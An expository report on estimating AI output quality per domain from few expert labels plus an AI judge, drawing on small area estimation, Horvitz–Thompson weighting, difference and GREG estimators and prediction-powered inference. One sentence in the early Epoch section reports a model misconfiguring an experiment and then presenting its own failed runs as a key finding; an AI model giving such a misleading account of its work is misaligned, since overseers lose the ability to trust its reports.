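# Evaluating AI outputs with few expert labels: methods from small area estimation

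## Why a few labels per domain are not enough

Survey statisticians use small area estimation to estimate an average, such as a poverty or literacy rate, for each of many districts or social groups when interviewers have reached only a few people in each. They combine the interviews with other information, such as census records or results from similar districts. People who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem. They want to know how well a system handles each kind of task, but experts can grade only a few outputs of each kind. Another AI model can grade all the outputs cheaply, but it makes mistakes.

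In this report, a *label* is a trusted grade of one AI output, usually from a human expert. A *judge* is an AI model that grades outputs cheaply but makes errors. A *domain* is a subgroup of outputs that gets its own estimate, such as a medical specialty or a type of task.

A single average over all domains is much easier to obtain, but it can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many test sets. On software engineering alone, it trailed by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for its purpose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,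 which led their test set overall but did badly at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, from chip design to law, so an even split would put about 19 in each. So few tasks give only weak evidence about a domain, though Lee's result for the earlier version points the same way.

Reporting results separately for each domain is called disaggregated evaluation. Its cost depends on how outputs are graded, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. When a task has a known answer, a program can check the output, and the expense is in running the system. They cite a 2022 figure of $9,337 in usage fees for running one model through HELM, a large suite of tests. When a task is open-ended, such as writing a long answer to a medical question, a competent person usually has to read the output. A deployed system's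 past conversations already exist, so the only cost of evaluating them is having someone read them.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work illustrates what the reading involves. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from their own work in five areas, including graphic design and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They held each output to the standard they expect of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average, and that the evaluation took more work than most standard test sets do. One reason is that only a grader who knows how experiments on AI models work would catch a mistake like the one GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other models. It capped the length of their output too low, so 22% of the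 runs returned no answer, and then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Hand grading also exposes shortcomings that a high index score can hide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a November round with newer models, none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

With 11 tasks in five areas, each model has only about two graded outputs per area. Hong and colleagues observed that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and this contrast is believable because six models showed it. But two outputs are too few to determine whether a particular model is weak at research design. A long rubric helps less than one might hope, because a model that misreads the assignment fails many items at once.

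The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, is also labor-intensive to score. Human evaluators compare every deliverable with one that a paid professional made, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The index's headline figure, 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, combines architecture, audio, data analysis and many other kinds of work.

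### Literacy in 115 districts

Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, estimate the share of women aged 15 to 49 who can read in each district of Zambia, a typical problem in official statistics. Their data come from the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. Its designers started from 36,770 clusters, the small enumeration areas of the 2022 census. They split each of the country's 10 provinces into an urban and a rural part and drew 545 clusters at random across the resulting 20 strata, giving larger clusters a higher chance of selection. They then took 25 households in each selected cluster, for a target of 13,625 households.

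Such a sample is large enough for a national figure, but Zambia has 115 districts, so each has on average about 118 sampled households, in fewer than five clusters. Neighbours tend to resemble one another (they may well have gone to the same school), so 118 households in five places provide less information than 118 scattered ones. The designers also organised the draw by province, so no district was guaranteed its share of the sample. Provincial figures are a poor substitute because governments often plan schooling and allocate resources at district level.

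Interviewing several times as many women would solve the problem, but it would cost several times as much. A cheaper method is to use covariates, which are facts known for every district that correlate with literacy, such as how urban the district is. A statistician can estimate the relation between the covariates and literacy from all the districts together, then apply it where interviews are scarce. The risk is that some district doesn't follow the pattern, and its estimate is wrong but appears precise.

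*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of small area estimation to language models. It treats each topic in a test set as a small area and estimates a model's accuracy on that topic, in some experiments from ten questions.

| Literacy survey | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| District | Domain, such as a medical specialty |
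| All women aged 15 to 49 in the district | All of the system's outputs in the domain |
| Interview with a sampled woman | Label on a sampled output |
| Census covariate | Judge's score |
| National literacy rate | Overall pass rate |

The fourth row is the loosest fit. A census covariate is only correlated with literacy, whereas a judge's score is meant to measure the same thing as the label, and it is available for every output. A judge can therefore be far more useful than most covariates, but it is also easier to misuse. Evaluators publish judges' average scores as if they were pass rates, though nobody would publish a district's urban share as its literacy rate.

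### Forty specialties, twenty labels each

In a hypothetical example, an AI system has answered medical questions in 40 specialties, with 2,000 answers in each. Physicians draw 20 answers at random from each specialty and mark each one pass or fail, which gives 800 labels. A judge grades all 80,000 answers.

Those 80,000 answers are the *finite population*: the complete, fixed set of outputs whose average quality the evaluator wants to know. Write $N_i$ for the number of answers in specialty $i$, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if physicians would pass answer $j$ in that specialty and 0 if they would fail it. The *domain mean* is then

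$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} y_{ij},$$

which is simply the pass rate that physicians would arrive at if they graded all 2,000. It is a fixed number, and chance enters only through the choice of answers to grade.

This target is modest because it describes only these answers, not the ones the system will give next month. Fogliato and colleagues more ambitiously aim to estimate the accuracy a model would show on unlimited questions about a topic. That suits an evaluator who wants to generalise, but it requires assuming that future questions will resemble the present ones. Kawano and colleagues prefer the finite population partly because it needs no such assumption and keeps its meaning when a system and its users change.

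In rheumatology the physicians pass 12 of their 20 answers. A *direct estimator* rests on a domain's own labels alone, and here it is just the sample mean, 12/20 = 0.60. *Bias* is the gap between the truth and the average that an estimator would give over all the samples chance might have drawn. For the mean of a simple random sample it is zero. Any one sample can miss badly all the same, and *sampling variance* measures how much the estimate would scatter from one draw to the next. Its square root is the standard error. With $n$ labels out of $N$ answers and an observed pass rate $\hat p$, it comes to roughly

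$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{0.99\times\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11.$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.38 to 0.82. Formulas better suited to small counts give similarly wide intervals. The Wilson interval, which Fogliato and colleagues use for accuracies, runs from 0.39 to 0.78. Someone deciding whether to let the system answer rheumatology patients therefore learns only that it gets between two in five and four in five answers right.

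The estimate of the overall pass rate is fairly precise. It uses all 800 labels, so its interval extends at most about 3.5 points on either side.

Having only 20 labels per specialty is most misleading when comparing specialties. Suppose the system's true pass rate were 0.60 in all 40 specialties. By chance alone, the worst-looking specialty would typically show about 7 passes in 20 and the best-looking 16 or 17. A chart of the results would range from 0.35 to 0.80 or 0.85, suggesting strengths and weaknesses that don't exist.

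The standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels. Estimating the rheumatology pass rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 310 labels. If the other specialties have similar pass rates, matching that precision in every specialty would take about 12,500 labels in total, more than 15 times as many as the physicians have supplied.

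### How good the answers are, and how good the judge is

The judge passes 85% of the 2,000 rheumatology answers. Since it graded every one, that figure has no sampling error. But it is an average of the judge's verdicts, and physicians disagreed with some of those verdicts when they graded 20 of the same answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians pass | 11 | 1 | 12 |
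| Physicians fail | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, which measures the quality of the AI's answers, 12 of 20 pass. The middle cells show how reliable the judge is. It agrees with the physicians on 14 of the 20 answers, passing 11 of the 12 good ones but also 5 of the 8 bad ones.

A judge's agreement with physicians reveals little about the quality of the system being evaluated, because the judge could agree with them perfectly about a terrible system or disagree often about an excellent one. The agreement rate also doesn't determine how wrong the judge's average is. Of the six disagreements, five were answers that only the judge passed and one was an answer that only the physicians passed, so the judge passed four too many. Had the disagreements split three and three, agreement would still be 70%, but the judge would have passed 12 answers, the same number as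 the physicians.

A judge whose mistakes cancel out is good enough for estimating a pass rate, but not for a hospital that wants it to stop individual bad answers. A good agreement rate across all 40 specialties also would not guarantee much in rheumatology, where the judge might be unusually lenient.

So there are two candidate estimates for rheumatology, 0.60 from a few trusted labels and 0.85 from many fallible grades. To compare them, one needs a measure that counts both kinds of error. The standard choice is *mean squared error* (MSE), the expected squared distance between estimate and truth:

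$$\text{MSE}(\hat\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2\big] = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

The second equality holds because the error is the estimate's deviation from its own average plus the difference between that average and the truth. The cross term is zero after squaring and averaging because the deviations average to zero.

The physicians' estimate has no bias, so its MSE is its variance, about 0.012. The judge's estimate has no variance, so its MSE is its squared bias. If the judge's estimate were 5 points too high over the full 2,000 answers, its MSE would be 0.0025, about a fifth of the physicians'. If it were 20 points too high, as it was on the 20 graded answers, its MSE would be 0.04, more than three times the physicians'. The two MSEs are equal when the judge's bias is 11 points, the same size as the physicians' standard error.

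A biased estimate can therefore be better than an unbiased one, and small area estimation depends on this. But the evaluator does not know the judge's bias and has only 20 labels to estimate it with. The evaluator can still use both sources instead of choosing between them, either by correcting the judge's average with the labels or by applying shrinkage, which pulls a noisy specialty's estimate toward a prediction learned from the other specialties.

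Either way, someone has to determine how far to trust the result, and three ideas from survey practice are relevant. An estimate is design-consistent if it converges on the true value as labels accumulate, whether or not any model behind it is right. MSE estimation measures the likely error of each domain's estimate, including bias, when the true value is unknown. Benchmarking in survey statistics means adjusting the domain estimates until they combine to match a reliable overall figure, such as the pass rate from the 800 labels, and is unrelated to AI test sets.

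## Choosing which outputs to label

The physicians' conclusions about rheumatology all depend on having drawn the 20 answers at random. If they had graded answers that patients complained about, 12 passes out of 20 would describe only that kind of answer, and the physicians could not detect the bias from the judge's grades or the labels from other specialties.

Random selection does not require equal chances. In a *probability sample*, every output has a known chance of selection, and none has a chance of zero. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the chance that answer $j$ in specialty $i$ gets a label, and $S_i$ the set of answers that do. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each label by that chance:

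$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\in S_i}\frac{y_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}.$$

In rheumatology, every answer had a 20/2,000 chance of being labeled, so each label stands for 100 answers and the estimate is the ordinary sample mean, 0.60. The weights change the estimate when some answers are more likely to be labeled than others. Suppose the physicians had instead graded 10 of the 300 answers that the judge failed and passed 3 of them, and had graded 10 of the 1,700 that the judge passed and passed 7 of them. The raw pass rate would be 0.50. But each label in the smaller group would stand for 30 answers and each in the larger group for 170, so the estimate would be (3 × 30 + 7 × 170)/2,000 = 0.64.

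The estimator is unbiased because an answer enters the sum with probability $\pi_{ij}$ and then contributes $y_{ij}/\pi_{ij}$, which averages out to $y_{ij}$. This holds however the judge behaves and whatever makes an answer good. But the answers must actually be drawn with these probabilities, so a computer should make the draw and record them. If a reviewer picks answers "at random" by scrolling through a log, there are no known probabilities to divide by. Weighting also can't recover answers that are missing from the log.

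### Labels from complaints and flags

Kawano and colleagues observe that in deployed systems, a conversation often reaches a human grader because a user complained, a filter flagged it or a reviewer found it interesting. Nobody knows how likely each conversation was to be selected, and that likelihood probably depends on how good the output was. An evaluator can try to model the selection process, but the labels alone cannot show whether the model is right, because checking it would require grades for the outputs that nobody graded.

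The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), gave an exact expression for the error of such a sample. Let $R_j$ be 1 if output $j$ has a label and 0 if not, and let $f=n/N$ be the labelled fraction. Then

$$\bar y_{\text{labelled}}-\bar y_{\text{all}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $y$ over all $N$ outputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $y$. The derivation is short. The covariance of $R$ and $y$ equals $f$ times the error on the left. It also equals $\rho\sigma$ times the standard deviation of $R$, which is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Equating the two and dividing by $f$ gives the result.

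The identity holds for any sample. In a random sample, $\rho$ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt N$. It can be much larger than that and still look negligible when selection depends on quality.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 participants rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants saw several responses at a time and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1. To imitate a stream of labels that over-represents unhappy users, the researchers sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, then analysed the sample as though it were random.

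At a 5% budget, or about 3,400 labels, the correlation between being labelled and the rating was only 0.029 in absolute value. Meng's identity gives a bias of $0.029\times\sqrt{0.95/0.05}\approx 0.13$ standard deviations in the mean rating. The typical error of $n$ random labels is about $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, so the 3,400 labels were about as accurate as 63 random ones.

Collecting more labels made matters worse in one respect. The bias persisted as the budget grew, while the coverage of the 95% intervals, meaning the share of them that contained the true value, fell well below 95%. The intervals kept narrowing around the wrong number. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If the bias were 0.13 standard deviations in each of the study's domains, which cross the 21 models with three types of conversation, coverage would be about 84% with a 5% sample and under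 50% with a 20% sample. (Meng's formula might seem to promise that the bias shrinks as $f$ rises. It would if $\rho$ stayed fixed, but when graders keep preferring one kind of output at the same ratio, $\rho$ rises along with $f$.)

An AI judge would not have corrected the estimate. The judge in the study scored chosen and rejected responses only about 5 points apart, while participants' own ratings differed by about 28, so it missed most of the difference that drove the selection. The labelled sample would therefore have misrepresented the judge's errors too.

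The selection in this demonstration was artificial but mild. Kawano and colleagues set its strength so that the bias matched that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. People who file complaints are presumably far less representative than the members of such a panel.

### Dividing the budget

Once the evaluator has decided to sample outputs at random, they must also decide how many to label in each domain. Three rules are common, where $n$ is the total number of labels and $m$ is the number of domains.

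| Rule | Labels for domain $i$ | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $n\,N_i/N$ | A good overall average, with no prior knowledge of the judge's errors |
| Equal | $n/m$ | Usable estimates for every domain, and comparisons between them |
| Neyman | $n\,N_i\sigma_i/\sum_k N_k\sigma_k$ | The most precise overall average |

The 40 medical specialties are all the same size, so proportional and equal allocation both give 20 labels each. If one specialty had 8,000 answers and another had 500, proportional allocation at the same 1% rate would give them 80 and 5 labels. At a pass rate of 0.6, the standard errors would be about 0.05 and 0.22, and the smaller specialty's estimate would be close to useless. Equal allocation would bring both standard errors to about 0.11 but make the overall estimate somewhat less precise.

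Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives more labels to domains that are large or hard to predict. In the table, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the quantity the labels are used to estimate. When a judge has graded every output and the labels are used only to correct its grades, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, $y_{ij}$ minus the judge's grade. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount needs few labels, because any one label reveals the error.

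In rheumatology the judge disagreed with the physicians on 6 of 20 answers, and its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.51. Suppose that in dermatology it had disagreed on only 1 of 20, for a standard deviation of 0.22. Neyman allocation would then give 28 of the two specialties' 40 labels to rheumatology and 12 to dermatology. Compared with an equal split, this lowers the variance of their combined average by about 14%, a modest gain given how much the standard deviations differ. It also makes the dermatology estimate less precise, which is a drawback for anyone who needs that estimate.

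In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) found even smaller gains on real data. They used two collections of school essays that people had already graded in full, with ChatGPT as the judge, and assumed a budget for human grades on 30% of the essays. They also tried *stratifying* by the judge's score: sorting the essays into groups by that score and drawing a set number from each. The figures below are variances relative to the variance when people grade every essay.

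| Method | 5,294 essays from a reading trial | 25,996 persuasive essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only, simple random sample | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| Judge corrected with a simple random sample | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Judge corrected, stratified, proportional | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Judge corrected, stratified, Neyman | 2.35 | 1.88 |

Stratifying helped because ChatGPT overrated essays more when it gave them higher scores. In the trial's control group, it overrated the essays it scored lowest by about half a point on average and those it scored highest by 1.75 points. A simple random sample may contain too many high-scoring or low-scoring essays, and stratifying prevents that. Neyman allocation reduced the variance by only another 3 or 4%, even though Mozer and colleagues calculated it from the true error spreads, which no real evaluator would have. They recommend proportional allocation as the default.

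The physicians could apply the same idea within each specialty. The judge passed 85% of the rheumatology answers, so they would label 17 answers that it passed and 3 that it failed. Their actual draw happened to contain 16 and 4.

But Mozer and colleagues were estimating a single overall quantity, so their advice doesn't cover how to divide labels among domains that each need an estimate. In a test with 34 task types, Kawano and colleagues allocated labels in proportion to each type's size. With a 10% budget, the smallest type got about 15 labels and the largest got 67. An evaluator who needs both domain estimates and an overall average can guarantee every domain a minimum number of labels and distribute the rest in proportion to size. The Horvitz–Thompson weights then give each domain its proper share of the overall average.

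### Failures too rare to show up

Twenty labels are least useful for detecting rare problems. If the physicians also look for dangerous advice and find none in the 20 rheumatology answers, the highest rate of dangerous answers compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^{20}=0.05$, which gives $p\approx0.14$. As many as one answer in seven could therefore be dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 labels with no dangerous answers among them.

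The judge's ratings can help the physicians choose which answers to label. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 answers are dangerous and the judge marks 100 answers as suspicious, including 16 of the dangerous ones. A simple random sample of 20 would miss all the dangerous answers about 82% of the time. If the physicians instead label 10 randomly chosen suspicious answers and 10 randomly chosen from the other 1,900, they can expect to find one or two dangerous ones. They then weight each labeled suspicious answer by 10 and each of the other labeled answers by 190, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

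The standard error falls by about a third, from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The four dangerous answers that the judge missed limit the gain. They are unlikely to be sampled, but if one were, its weight of 190 would add 9.5 points to the estimated failure rate. That possibility accounts for most of the remaining variance. A better judge or more labels on the answers that look safe would reduce that variance. Labelling none of those answers would make the estimate look precise, but only by assuming that the judge misses nothing.

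Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has run a system of this kind daily for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item $j$ gets a sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

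where $C_j$ is its number of views that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draw favours risky items, and the small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that even an item with the lowest score can enter the sample. An item's chance on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and the estimator divides by that chance afterwards. With $\gamma=1$, the production setting, samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone, depending on the policy.

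Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, to test how large $\gamma$ can usefully be. With 10,000 draws, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$, even though a fifth of the sampled items were now violations. Sampling favored high-risk items so heavily that a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated every estimate. A standard diagnostic is Kish's effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2/\sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is a sampled item's weight in the estimate. At $\gamma=4$ it dropped to about 1% of the number of draws.

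To test the effect of a stale risk score, the researchers severely degraded the score in the same simulation. The interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. This is the main advantage of using a model only to choose which outputs to label. A bad model makes the estimate less precise, and the evaluator can see that loss in the wider interval.

The weighting does not correct errors in the labels, however. Pinterest's daily labels come from a language model, which the company checks against human decisions on a random subsample. When 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views produces about as many false alarms as true detections, and the measured rate roughly doubles.

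### What an audit of flagged cases can reveal

Many teams label only what their judge flags. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this carefully with 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim or excessive praise. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that the judges raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, and that only 24 of those flags were correct. The team rewrote the grading instructions, chose a model for each judge separately and, for most judges, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. The new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct.

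*Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%. The team audited every flag, so sampling error is not a concern, but the first audit relied partly on automatic rules, while people did all of the second. Precision is the right measure for MagicSchool, which wants to stop wasting its analysts' time.

The audit cannot measure how many failures went unflagged, because nobody checked a random sample of the 2,410 cases, out of 2,482, that had no flag after the changes. If the two audits are comparable, the counts of correct flags suggest that the original judges missed at least 19 real failures that the new ones caught, even though the original judges raised 45 times as many flags.

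Rohlfs and colleagues addressed part of this with 570 invented cases of blatant failure, and every judge caught all of the cases meant for it. This suggests that the judges could still catch blatant failures under the gentler instructions. But some judges had only 12 such cases, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, and the team warns that the result does not extend to moderate or borderline failures.

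Labeling a random sample of the unflagged cases would help estimate how many failures the judges missed, but it would take many labels. If people checked 100 of the 2,410 and found no failures, the rest could still contain about 70, more than the 43 that the judges found.

### Picked test questions against random ones

Designers of test sets face a similar choice when running a model on every question costs too much. One approach is to find a small subset of questions on which past models' results predicted their full scores well. A new model then answers only those questions, and a formula fitted to the past models estimates its full score from the results.

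Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 test sets. Taking a random subset and predicting the missing answers with a regression outperformed most of them. All the methods relied on the new model resembling the old ones. When the new model was stronger than any model used to fit the formula, few methods beat the plain average of a random subset. They concluded that prediction fails where it is most needed, in evaluating new models of unknown ability. A version that used random labels to correct the predictions beat the plain average consistently, but modestly.

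Later work found similar results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted its methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. With a tenth of the questions, the plain average score on a random sample beat every method except the bias-corrected one. Selected subsets are sometimes more accurate than random ones. In *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026), random 5% subsets of the test set TruthfulQA missed the full score by 5.1 points on average, while the well-known selection method TinyBenchmarks missed by 4.5 and another method, Anchor Points, by 7.8. An evaluator cannot tell from the selected questions alone whether they will do better or worse than a random sample.

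It would be wrong to conclude that models should have no say in the selection. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, let a model steer the choice of questions while keeping every probability known. Their method learns from past results which abilities each question demands. As the new model answers questions, the method updates its prediction $\hat p_j$ that the model will get question $j$ right. At step $t$ it draws a question $I$ with probability $q_t(I)$, observes the result $z_I$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) and computes

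$$\phi_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_I-\hat p_I}{N\,q_t(I)}.$$

The first term is the predicted score. The second corrects it by dividing the prediction error by the probability that the question was drawn, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The final estimate is the average of the $\phi_t$, and it is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. If the true chances of success $p_j$ were known, the best policy would draw questions with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, which favours questions with $p_j$ near 1/2. The method approximates this policy and mixes in a small uniform component, so that no question's chance of being drawn gets close to zero.

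Wu and colleagues fitted the method to about 2,200 older models and tested it on 2,200 newer ones. With complete records for the older models, it matched the precision of uniform random sampling with a quarter to a fifth of the questions, and coverage stayed close to 95% even for the newest models. The reduction depends on those records, and on a test set with none of its own, the gain was at most 1.32-fold. A hospital evaluating its first medical system would be in much the same position, with only a judge's scores to help it choose which outputs to label.

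An evaluator who chooses questions one at a time may also be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks clear. Ordinary 95% intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so checking them after every label raises the chance that at least one will miss the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals whose guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops.

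### Using the labels that already exist

Most organisations that run an AI system already have graded complaints, and discarding them would be wasteful. Kawano and colleagues, who review the subject in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), point out that combining such data with a probability sample guards against their selection bias.

The safest way is to treat the complaints as a group of their own. Suppose that 150 of the 2,000 rheumatology answers drew complaints, and that physicians had already graded all 150 and passed 45. They now draw 20 answers at random from the other 1,850 and pass 13. The complaints need no weighting, since each one was certain to get a label, and the estimate is

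$$\frac{45+1{,}850\times 13/20}{2{,}000}\approx 0.62.$$

Pooling all 170 labels would give 58/170, or 0.34. Treating complaints separately doesn't require knowing why people complain, but it works only if physicians grade every complaint or a random sample of them. It also improves precision very little when complaints are a small share of all answers.

The evaluator can instead use complaints to improve the judge, for example when writing its instructions or training it, and then use fresh random labels to measure the errors that remain. A biased set of complaints may produce a worse judge, but it cannot bias the final estimate, because only the random labels determine the correction.

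The evaluator can also weight the non-random labels so that they resemble the whole population. This means using recorded facts, such as an output's length or topic, to estimate its chance of having been graded, then weighting its label by the inverse of that chance. This would have worked well in the PRISM demonstration, because selection depended only on whether the participant had chosen the response, which the dataset records. If people complain for reasons that aren't recorded, the weights will leave some bias, which the evaluator can check for with a random sample.

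Finally, the evaluator can take a weighted average of the two estimates. If the non-random set has bias $B$ and negligible variance, and the random sample has variance $V$, the mean squared error is smallest when the random sample gets weight $B^2/(B^2+V)$. With PRISM's 3,400 non-random labels and 63 random ones, $B^2$ and $V$ are about equal, so equal weights would halve the mean squared error of either source. But the evaluator has to estimate $B$ from the same 63 random labels, and that estimate has a typical error as large as $B$ itself. With 400 random labels, the bias would be easy to detect, but adding the non-random set could then reduce the mean squared error by only about 14%.

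## Correcting an AI judge with a few labels

In the invented rheumatology data, the judge passes 85% of the 2,000 answers, and physicians pass 12 of the 20 they graded. A simple identity shows how to combine the two. Write $f_{ij}$ for the judge's grade of answer $j$ in specialty $i$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then

$$\theta_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} f_{ij}+\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}(y_{ij}-f_{ij}).$$

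The first term is the judge's average, which the evaluator knows exactly. The second is the average gap between the physicians' grade and the judge's, which nobody knows without grading everything. But it is an average over a finite population like any other, so a random sample can estimate it. The *difference estimator* replaces it with the average gap on the labelled answers:

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} f_{ij}+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in S_i}(y_{ij}-f_{ij}).$$

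The judge passed 16 of the 20 labelled answers and the physicians passed 12, so the average gap is −0.20 and the estimate is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. (If some answers had a higher chance of selection than others, each gap would need the sampling weight described in the previous section.)

This estimator is unbiased. Every answer is equally likely to be sampled, so the sample's average gap, averaged over all possible samples, equals the population's average gap. Adding the judge's average gives $\theta_i$. This holds however the judge assigns its grades, as long as they don't depend on which answers the physicians drew. The estimate would be unbiased even if the judge graded by coin toss, or failed every good answer and passed every bad one.

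A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The variance is $(1-n_i/N_i)\,S_e^2/n_i$, where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the gaps. In rheumatology, 14 of the 20 gaps are 0, five are −1 and one is +1, which gives a standard error of 0.117. The physicians' labels alone give 0.112, so the evaluator would have done slightly better to ignore the judge. (Both figures leave out the factor $1-n_i/N_i$, which would lower them by half a percent.)

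### Tuning how far to rely on the judge

The difference estimator can be rearranged as the physicians' pass rate plus an adjustment. The judge passed 80% of the labelled answers but 85% of all answers, which suggests that the sample is a little worse than the population, so the estimator adds the missing 5 points to the physicians' 0.60. That would be right if every extra pass from the judge were worth an extra pass from the physicians. The generalized regression estimator, or GREG, adds only a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap:

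$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{GREG}}=\bar y_{S_i}+\lambda\,(\bar f_i-\bar f_{S_i}),$$

where $\bar y_{S_i}$ and $\bar f_{S_i}$ are averages over the labelled answers and $\bar f_i$ is the judge's average over all of them. With $\lambda=0$ the judge drops out, and with $\lambda=1$ this is the difference estimator. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased, because the bracket averages to zero over repeated samples.

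The best $\lambda$ is the one that minimises the variance, which is proportional to

$$\text{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,F)+\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(F),$$

with $Y$ for the physicians' grade and $F$ for the judge's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,F)}{\text{Var}(F)},$$

the slope of an ordinary regression of physicians' grades on the judge's. Substituting it back leaves $\text{Var}(Y)(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two grades. At best, then, the judge multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$. The quadratic also shows when the judge does harm. Any $\lambda$ between 0 and $2\lambda^*$ beats labels alone, so the plain difference estimator, with $\lambda=1$, helps only if $\lambda^*$ is above one half.

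In rheumatology the slope is 0.44, just too low. GREG gives 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.62, with a standard error of 0.105. When a judge only passes or fails answers, the slope and the estimate follow from two pass rates. The physicians passed 11 of the 16 answers that the judge passed and 1 of the 4 that it failed, so the slope is 0.69 − 0.25 = 0.44. The judge passed 85% of all answers and failed 15%, and weighting the two rates by these shares gives the estimate, 0.85 × 0.69 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.62.

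The correlation between judge and physicians is 0.36, so $1-\rho^2$ is 0.87, and 20 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 23 without it. The gain is small even though the judge agrees with the physicians on 14 of the 20 answers, because a judge that passed 80% of answers at random would agree with them on about 11. For 20 labels to match the precision of 40, the judge would have to agree on 17 or 18 answers, assuming its errors were split roughly evenly between false passes and false fails.

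### The same formula in two fields

Cassel, Särndal and Wretman discussed both estimators in *Biometrika* in 1976 for finite-population surveys, where the auxiliary data are typically census or administrative records. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in *Science* to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic then added the tuning parameter $\lambda$ in *PPI++* (2023). In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), Hofer, Maynez and colleagues applied the approach to AI judges that grade summaries and answers to questions. They found that judges with discrete verdicts need a better estimator than the plain difference estimator.

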